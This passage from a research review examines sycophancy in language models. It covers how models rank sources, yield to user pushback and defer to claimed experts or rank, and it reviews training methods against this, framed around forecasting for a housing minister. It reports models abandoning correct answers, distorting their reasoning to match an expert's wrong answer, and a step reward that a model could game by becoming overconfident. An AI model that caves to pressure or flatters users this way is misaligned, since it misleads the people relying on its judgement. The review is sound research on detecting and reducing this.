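The same team attributed claims to different people and ranked these sources by how much they influenced model answers. A professor who specialised in the topic had more influence than a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". A user who insisted on an answer had more influence than the professor or a user who said the answer might be right. Only the user gained influence by insisting; a professor or stranger who "insisted" had less effect than one who "said" the same thing.

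Base models already had this ranking. Across ten such comparisons on each of the four sets of questions, the direction was the same in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Later training mainly changed the gaps between ranks. In the base models, the push from a professor's statement or the user's opinion was about 1 greater than the push from a sentence that merely mentioned an option. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it was between 2 and 4 greater. The Llama family hardly changed.

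Part of the effect has nothing to do with evidence, though models may be showing good judgement when they give more weight to a professor's opinion than a stranger's. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved models at least half as much as the professor's statement did. Models also moved toward the answer named by a stranger who was nearly always wrong, even though his choice should have counted against that answer. An opinion test for forecasts should therefore include a prompt that mentions a number without endorsing it. If the minister says "60%" and the forecast rises, some of the rise may occur just because the number is in the prompt.

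Larger models distinguished between sources better. In the released versions of Qwen2.5, the unreliable stranger's opinion had less effect than a bare mention by only 0.2 at 7 billion parameters, but by 3.6–4.3 at 14 billion and above. The professor's influence also grew relative to the user's as model size increased. The user's opinion had slightly more effect in the 7-billion-parameter version, by 0.25, while the professor's had more effect in the largest version, by up to 1.8. Results from small models may therefore understate how much current systems account for a source's reliability.

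### Why pushback behaves differently

Giving in to a bare objection seems to come largely from training as an assistant, whereas the ranking of sources comes from learning to predict text. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the team could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they held most firmly. Every later version gave up more answers. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The released assistants abandoned over half of the answers they had held loosely and 6–52% of those they had held most firmly.

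The base models were less steady on questions with only two options, where objecting to one answer amounts to suggesting the other. The minister's reply that 40% is too low similarly gives the model a direction to move in.

A user's wrong suggestion had a much larger effect after the model's first answer than before it. On questions they had answered correctly, the later versions adopted 12–52% of wrong suggestions when the user said "I think the answer is X" in the opening prompt, and 61–100% when the user said it in reply to the model's answer. All versions of OLMo 2 after the base stage gave up every one of their firmest answers.

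That is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a given opinion should shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting point, so it should overturn loosely held answers far more often than firm ones. Qwen2.5's assistant came closest to this pattern, switching nearly always on its loosest answers and about a quarter of the time on its firmest. MUSE also gave its suggestion after the first answer and found much less switching, but it used larger models, and the message in its main test expressed no opinion.

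Outcome training on single prompts gives a forecaster no practice at responding to objections. It could therefore weigh the minister's view sensibly when that view appears in the question, but still give in when the minister objects to its answer.

### Does claimed expertise matter?

*When Truth Is Overridden* concluded that a user's claimed expertise has little effect on whether a model agrees, but several later experiments found large effects. Separating experts who speak for themselves from experts whom someone else mentions resolves most of the conflict.

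*When Truth Is Overridden* added a line to each question in which the user described their skill in a subject, for example as a "rookie" or an "authority", and then stated a wrong answer. A second version described a third person instead of the user ("they believe"). The table shows how often each model gave the person's wrong answer.

| Model | User is a beginner | User is advanced | Third person is a beginner | Third person is advanced |
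|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

A user's expertise had little effect on agreement except in Pythia, though Llama and Qwen agreed slightly less with advanced users than with beginners. A third person's expertise raised agreement by 6–11 points in the four models trained to follow instructions but had no consistent effect in the three without that training.

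Llama accepted a wrong answer about half the time when the user claimed to be a beginner, but only a quarter of the time when the beginner was someone else. Inexperience made it less likely to accept other people's answers, but not the user's. A forecaster that did the same would give weight to the minister's opinion simply because the minister was asking.

The experiments that found large effects all attributed the opinion to a third person rather than the user. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, added a hint to medical exam questions, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". Three models with 8–9 billion parameters normally got about 60% of the questions right, but only 15–34% when the physician endorsed a wrong answer. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

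Joswin and colleagues give three reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. They identified experts by recognised positions rather than by descriptions of their skills, the experts' field always matched the question, and the hints were in the third person. The table favours the third reason, because the same kind of skill description affected four models when it applied to someone other than the user. The second reason is less certain. Joswin and colleagues say the earlier experiment paired experts with subjects at random, but the earlier paper's description of its prompts could also mean that the expert's subject matched the question.

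In MUSE, too, the expert was someone other than the user, although Guo and colleagues describe the test as one of the user's perceived expertise. The message said that the attending physician, or a panel of senior economists, had suggested the new answer. On economics questions, this made Mistral and Qwen more likely to give up answers they were certain of. GPT-5.4 became more likely to give up answers it was uncertain of, and Olmo yielded more in both cases. The professor in the source ranking was also a third person. None of these experiments compared a user who claims a recognised profession with one who doesn't, so they don't show how a model would respond to a user who says "I am the housing minister".

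Expert opinion can also distort a model's reasoning. In one of Joswin and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 worked out the correct lab values for a diabetic patient, then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted them. In another, Qwen3 changed its claim about which disease causes a caramel-like odour to fit the physician's answer. A forecasting model that deferred in this way might misstate how often similar policies had succeeded, so that its explanation appeared to support the higher forecast.

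### When deferring to an expert improves accuracy

A model that trusts physicians more than students is not necessarily sycophantic. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested right and wrong endorsements on 11 models, with four levels of expertise in each of medicine, law and mathematics. In general, as the endorser's expertise rose, wrong endorsements did more harm and right ones did more good.

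One model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 54.3% of a set of medical questions correctly on its own. A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised this to 92.4%, and an endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it to 18.7%. If the physician is right a share r of the time, the model's expected accuracy is

0.924r + 0.187(1 − r)

This exceeds 54.3% once r is above about 48%, assuming that physicians are no more likely to err on questions that are hard for the model. Real physicians would probably do better than 48% on such questions, in which case this much deference would improve the model's answers. But endorsement by first-year students lowered the model's accuracy from 54.3% to 41.6%, even when the students were right.

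Experiments that supply only wrong endorsements can't show this benefit and, like Huang and colleagues' persuasion test, would reward a model for ignoring everyone.

Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models were about as susceptible as other models. This is weak evidence about forecasters that reason before answering, because the team read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models reason first.

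### Users compared with sources

Models may have partly separate ways of handling a user's opinion and a source's. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, either from a "verified source" or from a user who said "I'm a domain expert". The source usually had more effect. In one comparison on 512 questions, GPT-OSS-20B preferred the wrong answer 75% of the time when the source endorsed it and 25% when the user did. The figures for Qwen3.5 were 72% and 52%. Neither endorsement made Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to give a wrong answer. The experiment had no lay user for comparison, so it can't show how much the claim of expertise contributed.

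Kumar and Chopra then removed the pattern of internal activity that distinguished prompts with a source's endorsement from prompts without one. This cut GPT-OSS-20B's agreement with wrong sources by 78 percentage points but raised its agreement with wrong users by 8 points. Removing the corresponding pattern for users reduced agreement with users by 16 points and with sources by 9. The two effects were less separate in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source pattern also cut agreement with users by 37 points.

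If models handle sources and users separately, a forecaster could learn from news articles how little ministers' predictions are worth, as suggested earlier, and still be no harder for its own user to sway. The evidence for this is indirect, because removing a pattern of activity from a model is very different from training it, and training might change how the model treats both sources and users.

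### Political and organisational rank

A minister's authority comes mainly from office rather than expertise. Five searches of arXiv found no experiment that varied a human user's political or organisational rank while keeping their expertise the same, though one may exist that the searches missed.

The closest test of rank is *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), which had models play both sides of a conversation. It gave them roles such as manager and employee, or chief financial officer and accountant, and told one to persuade the other. With all six models, persuaders succeeded more often when they had the higher rank, by 1.6–6.4 percentage points. With GPT-5, superiors succeeded 18.2% of the time and subordinates 15.7%.

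These differences are small, and deference may not fully explain them. A model playing a manager might argue more forcefully than one playing an employee. Vijjini and colleagues also switched both roles together, so the superior always faced a subordinate. An assistant talking to a minister has no such role unless its instructions give it one.

Giving the model a rank can have a larger effect. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rate the sentiment of film reviews, then see each other's ratings. The copy introduced as a "junior trainee" moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the "senior expert and team leader". The labels combine rank with expertise, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and made the weaker model senior, the labels had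 no effect and both models deferred about three-quarters of the time. A developer could still test whether a forecasting model yields less when its instructions call it a senior adviser instead of an assistant.

A tester could isolate the effect of rank by asking the model the same forecasting question as a minister and as a junior official, both of whom have read the same internal report. If the model shifts further toward the minister's opinion, the extra shift could be deference to office. It could also reflect a reasonable guess that the minister knows more than the report contains, so the prompt would need to rule out that extra knowledge.

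The earlier invented example can also test whether a model accounts for the minister's motives. A minister's prediction of success should raise a 40% forecast only to about 41%. If ministers predict failure for the remaining policies (5% of those that succeed and 10% of those that fail), a prediction of failure should lower the same forecast to 25%. A model that moved its forecast equally far in log-odds for both predictions would be giving weight to the minister's office and ignoring what the minister had to gain.

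## Training on prompts that contain the user's opinion

Training on neutral prompts gives a model no direct practice at handling a user's opinion, so several teams have put opinions and pushback into the training prompts. Their methods differ mainly in whether they reward the model for repeating the answer it gives when the prompt contains no opinion, for following the evidence in the prompt, or for being correct. In forecasting, the choice of reward determines whether the model learns to ignore the user's opinion or to judge how much weight it deserves.

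### Repeating the neutral answer

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt containing the user's opinion as it would answer the same prompt without it. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and saved its responses. They then added a remark suggesting a randomly chosen answer and trained the model to give its saved response anyway. The method needs no answer key because the training target is the model's own original response.

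The team measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. Training cut this effect from 23 percentage points to 3 on new sets of questions. The effect fell only to 16 points in a control model that had an equal amount of training on its own answers to neutral prompts.

The model also became better at resisting pushback, which wasn't in its training. The share of its correct answers that it changed after "Are you sure?" fell from 50% to 17%, compared with 39% for the control. Written arguments for a wrong answer still swayed it, and their effect fell only from 67 points to 59. Training with dozens of paraphrases of the suggestion reduced eight untrained kinds of bias by an average of 37%, compared with 20% for training with a single wording.

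Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried the method on newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They also tested a version that trains the model's internal activations, instead of its output, to match those on the neutral prompt. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | After matching outputs | After matching activations |
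|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on neutral prompts never fell by more than 2.5 points. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the team instead trained it on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer applying the method to a forecaster should generate the target forecasts with the current model, because an older model's forecasts could undo what the model learned from outcome training.

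In both the training prompts and the test that Irpan and colleagues used, the user always preferred a wrong answer. A model could therefore have scored as resistant by learning to avoid whatever answer the user named. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answers at random to prevent this.

If a forecaster tells the official 40%, consistency training would teach it to tell the minister 40% as well. That is the right forecast if the minister's opinion carries no information. But the same training would make the model ignore a user who is right three times in four, even though using that user's opinion could improve its Brier score. BayesSFT has the same drawback, because it trained a model to give the same forecast whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the broader risk that consistency training might teach models to ignore too much of the prompt.

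### Separating authority from evidence

Mohsin and colleagues designed a reward for resisting pressure while still following evidence. For each question, they wrote two passages of evidence supporting opposite answers. For example, on whether governments should introduce a universal basic income, one passage described a Finnish pilot in which recipients kept working and felt better. The other cited a cost estimate and research that found such schemes reduce the labour supply.

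The team first recorded the model's answer to each passage with no user opinion. They then added a user who favoured a basic income and claimed to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. Three levels of authority and two passages make six prompts per question. The user's opinion is the same in all six, so it contradicts the evidence in three.

A separate language model estimated whether each new answer agreed with or contradicted the earlier answer to the same passage. The reward combined five parts:

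R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g

- R_p, for resisting pressure, is higher when the answer doesn't contradict the earlier one.
- R_c, for following the evidence, is higher when the answer agrees with the earlier one.
- R_pos applies only when the evidence contradicts the user. It rewards taking the side of the evidence, so a vague answer earns little.
- R_g is a penalty for hedging and for agreeing with the user's opinion.
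- R_q applies only to mathematics and physics and is meant to reward factual correctness. Its formula is the same as for R_c, so in practice it gives extra weight to agreement with the earlier answer.

The Greek letters are weights that the team chose. Because each answer is always compared with an answer to the same passage, a model can't earn a high reward by repeating one position regardless of the evidence. However, R_g penalises agreement with the user even when the evidence supports the user. A forecaster trained with that penalty might learn to shift its forecasts away from users' opinions.

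The measured gains in resistance were small because the models already rarely gave way. Across seven models, the share of answers that stayed consistent under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. This measure counts an answer as consistent unless it clearly contradicts the earlier one, so evasive answers count as consistent.

It is harder to judge whether the models also became more responsive to evidence. The main text defines the score for this as an average probability, but some of the published values are negative, and an appendix defines the score as a correlation. The ablations do suggest that the parts of the reward have separate effects. Without R_p, for example, the difference between Llama 3.1's answers to mild and strong pressure rose about fivefold, while most other scores barely changed.

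The results on unfamiliar kinds of pressure are more informative. SycophancyEval, an older benchmark, includes questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Training reduced sycophancy on these by 16–17 percentage points in all five models tested, but the rates remained high, at 53–64%. On "Are you sure?" challenges, where the models seldom gave way, the reductions were at most about 4 points.

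The team also hid the pressure inside short stories, such as one about a physics teacher who made a mistaken claim in class. Llama 3.1 became about 2 points more consistent on average, but it didn't improve on opinion questions in which the user had a personal stake, such as three years spent arguing for a policy. A minister asking about their own housing policy has that kind of stake as well as authority, so training on claims of authority alone might not be enough to make a model resist the minister's opinion.

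A forecaster trained this way should use the results of the minister's pilot scheme, because the prompt would include them whether or not it included the minister's opinion. But it would learn to treat the opinion as worthless. The experiment kept the evidence in a passage separate from the user's message, so it doesn't show what the model would do with figures the minister supplied.

### Rewarding correct answers under pressure

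The correct answer can also serve as the training target. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) used it this way in SMART, a method they describe in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. The training prompts contained either pushback against a correct answer or a question that included a factual mistake by the user.

SMART first searches through possible lines of reasoning, exploring more branches where the model is less sure how to continue. It then rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the answer. Write H for the entropy of the model's possible answers:

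reward for a step = H before the step − H after the step

A correct final answer earns a further reward of 1. The team compared SMART with training on final answers alone, using GRPO, the algorithm that Turtel and colleagues adapted for forecasting. The table shows accuracy.

| Model and form of pressure | No pressure | Under pressure, untrained | Trained on final answers | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
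| Qwen2.5 7B, pushback | 57.8% | 13.2% | 45.2% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mistake in the question | 56.7% | 11.5% | 37.0% | 50.3% |
| Mistral 7B, pushback | 51.9% | 18.3% | 30.8% | 50.2% |
| Mistral 7B, mistake in the question | 48.4% | 8.1% | 31.4% | 42.6% |

The results for final answers are the most relevant here because they come from an ordinary reward for correctness, used on prompts that contain the pressure. This reward recovered much of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 before and after final training stages that weren't aimed at pressure. The comparison between the two experiments is loose because they used different models and tests, but it supports the idea that a reward makes models resist pressure only if the training includes it.

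The form of pressure also mattered. Llama 2 7B was right 6.8% of the time when the question contained the user's mistake. Training on final answers under pushback alone raised this only to 14.2%, while training with SMART on pushback raised it to 35.2%. A developer training a forecaster should probably include user opinions both in the question and in replies to the first forecast.

Resisting users sometimes meant rejecting correct suggestions. The team took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had an unsure user suggest the right answer. Qwen2.5 accepted 50.2% of these corrections after training on final answers, and 79.6% after SMART. The first figure may be low because users in training pushed back only on correct answers, so the model was never right to change its answer. Huang and colleagues' training against persuasion had the same flaw. A correctness reward can teach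 a model when to trust users only if some of the users in training are right.

SMART's reward for individual steps would work badly for forecasting. Moving from 60% to 95% reduces the entropy of a yes-or-no forecast from 0.97 bits to 0.29, so the step earns a reward even if 60% was the right forecast. A model could easily earn that reward by accepting the minister's assurances. A developer could instead ask for a forecast after every step and, once the outcome is known, reward each step by how much it improved the Brier score. The rewards would add up to the improvement from the first forecast to the last, and wouldn't favour certainty for its own sake.

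### Updating only when the user is right

A model can change its answer often without being good at recognising when it should. To measure this difference, Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions in *SycoBench-600*. If an assistant's first answer was right, the user expressed doubt, appealed to authority or suggested a wrong answer. If the first answer was wrong, the user suggested the right one.

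*Wavering Oracles* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formula for selectivity:

S = U − F

Selectivity is U − F, where U is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a right suggestion, and F is the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong one. A model that accepts 90% of right suggestions and 80% of wrong ones has a selectivity of 0.10, as does one that accepts 15% and 5%. The first is much more willing to update but no better at telling good advice from bad. Sinha also found that willingness to update didn't by itself imply selectivity in real assistants. In Tran's pushback experiment, Qwen2.5 7B corrected 70.4% of its wrong answers and abandoned 64.7% of its right ones, for a selectivity of about 0.06.

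Even a good score doesn't show that a model can judge how reliable a user is. Models are usually less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a model that gave every user equal weight would still change more of the wrong ones. A test of this ability should keep the question fixed and vary the user's track record.

Training can improve one of these rates while worsening the other. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four models to keep correct answers when the user disagreed. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often after this training, but it also became 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown a reference note with the relevant facts.

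Training on both kinds of example helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, resistance to pressure and the use of evidence still didn't improve together. Ma and colleagues also found that the parts of each model involved in yielding to pressure overlap considerably with those involved in responding to evidence, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

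The models also made less use of facts when these were attributed to the user. Before any training, Llama 3.1 corrected 61% of its wrong answers when it saw a reference note, but 54% when the user presented the same note as their own opinion. The other three models showed the same pattern. A forecaster might therefore defer to the minister's unsupported opinion and still make too little use of facts the minister supplied.

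*Resist, Update, Reject (2026)* explains why examples of resisting and updating may not teach a model whom to trust. Developers usually label the examples by the form of the message, which teaches the model to resist a bare assertion and accept one that comes with reasons. The labels would be the same even if everyone who gave reasons were unreliable, so the model can't learn from them who is reliable.

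The paper's alternative varies both the source's reliability and the model's initial confidence. If p is the model's confidence in its own answer and r is how often the source is right, the model should switch to the source's answer when r is greater than p. On a yes-or-no question, this is also when Bayes' rule puts the probability of the model's original answer below 50%. After training, Qwen2.5 7B made the right decision 84% of the time. It gave more weight to a source's stated accuracy than to its prestige, and it handled reliability levels that weren't in the training.

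This is the closest existing experiment to teaching a forecaster how much weight to give an opinion, though the model learned only when to switch answers. Suppose it is 80% sure that a policy will fail, and someone who is right 75% of the time expects success. Under the rule, the model keeps its original answer, but by Bayes' theorem it should also lower the probability it gives to failure to 57%.

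### An outcome-scored training set

Outcome training with opinions in the prompts could teach these partial adjustments. Suppose a developer has a resolved question about a housing policy that missed its target. Among similar policies, 40% met theirs. The developer writes one version of the question with no opinion, then versions with opinions from three kinds of user:

- An analyst who is right 75% of the time, whichever way the policy turns out.
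- A guesser whose opinions have no connection with the results.
- A minister who almost always predicts success, using the invented rates from the earlier example.

Each prompt includes the user's past record. For each kind of user, the table shows how many copies of each version to include per 100 opinions, the best forecast, and that forecast's Brier score on the failed policy.

| Version of the question | Copies if the policy missed its target | Copies if it had met its target | Best forecast of success | Brier score on the failed policy |
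|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 100 | 100 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Analyst expects success | 25 | 75 | 67% | 0.44 |
| Analyst expects failure | 75 | 25 | 18% | 0.03 |
| Guesser expects success | 50 | 50 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Guesser expects failure | 50 | 50 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Minister expects success | 90 | 95 | 41% | 0.17 |
| Minister expects failure | 10 | 5 | 25% | 0.06 |

The best forecasts come from counting results. Of 1,000 similar policies, 400 meet their targets. The analyst expects success for 300 of those 400 and for 150 of the 600 that fail. So when the analyst expects success, the policy succeeds in 300 of 450 cases, or 67%.

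On this policy, trusting an optimistic analyst produces the worst score in the table. But over all 1,000 policies, giving the analyst's opinions the right weight improves the average Brier score by 0.058, as with the well-informed users in the earlier example. A model therefore can't learn from a single resolved question how much weight to give anyone's opinion, so the developer needs many questions for each kind of user.

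The number of copies matters as much as the wording. If the training set included the optimistic and pessimistic versions of every question equally often for balance, the policy would succeed 40% of the time after either opinion, regardless of the record stated in the prompt. The analyst's opinions would then carry no more information than the guesser's, and outcome training would correctly teach the model to ignore both. The result would be much like consistency training, which gives 40% in every row.

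Some lessons in the training set affect the score far more than others. Learning the right response to the minister improves the average score by only about 0.002, because the minister is pessimistic about 80 policies in 1,000. The forecast should still change a lot when the minister is pessimistic. A developer could strengthen this lesson by adding more policies on which ministers were pessimistic, provided that the proportion of those policies that succeeded stayed the same.

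Invented opinions are easy to produce in the numbers needed, but real ones are better evidence of what users know. Forecasting sites have dated predictions from people whose accuracy can be measured. However, those people chose to make forecasts and be scored on them, and a minister defending a policy may be much less reliable. If the prompts don't include information that distinguishes the two, the model will apply what it learned about forecasters to ministers.

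Users can also lie about their records. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* uses test prompts in which a source has "a documented 90% accuracy rate". A model that learned to trust such statements could be misled by a user who invents one. The developer should either supply the record separately from the user's message or train on prompts in which some users exaggerate their records, so that the model learns to discount the claim.

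To include pushback in the training, the developer could show some opinions only after the model's first forecast and score its second forecast. This would change the model's forecasts, whereas MTCal learned from conversations with pushback but left the language model's answers unchanged. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, the training might still reduce the model's use of other evidence, so the developer should check how far ordinary news moves the forecast before and after training.

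### Preference training after outcome training

A developer who turns a forecaster into an assistant may follow outcome training with preference training, which could undo some of what it learned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when this happens. In an idealised model of preference training, the probability of each reply increases in proportion to exp(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of training. Write m₁ for the average of exp(βr) over replies that agree with the user's mistaken belief, and m₀ for the average over replies that don't. Then

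new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁/m₀

Preference training makes the model more sycophantic if m₁ is larger than m₀, and less sycophantic if m₁ is smaller. If m₁/m₀ is 3, a model that agreed with mistaken users 10% of the time before preference training would agree 25% of the time afterward, and one that agreed 1% of the time would agree about 3% of the time. Strong initial resistance therefore limits the increase, but enough preference training can still overcome it. If all agreeing replies had one reward and all other replies had another, doubling β would square the ratio to 9, and the model that started at 10% would agree 50% of the time.

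The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt in a set where the user had made a mistake, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training could therefore make a forecaster more resistant to a user's opinion on some questions and less resistant on others.

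The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that rewards favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may hold the mistaken opinion it contains. If they are right, a developer should be wary of using a minister's ratings to train the model that advises that minister.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief:

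λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

With a ratio of 3, the penalty exactly cancels the increase, and the model still agrees 10% of the time. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the model already had, and the researchers haven't tried this exact correction in a full training run. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and a list of prompts on which the user is wrong.

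That last requirement is hard to meet for forecasts, because nobody knows whether the minister is wrong until the policy has succeeded or failed. Using only resolved questions wouldn't fix this, because even the analyst is wrong a quarter of the time. Penalising the model for agreeing with analysts who turned out to be wrong, without rewarding it for agreeing with those who turned out to be right, would teach it to trust good analysts too little.

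Putting outcome training last would avoid the problem, as long as the prompts included opinions. If preference training has to come later, the developer could include some prompts that contain opinions and are scored on outcomes, and measure the log-odds shift for each kind of user before and after preference training. The model would have become more sycophantic if it shifted further toward the guesser's opinion, and worse at using good advice if it shifted less toward the analyst's.
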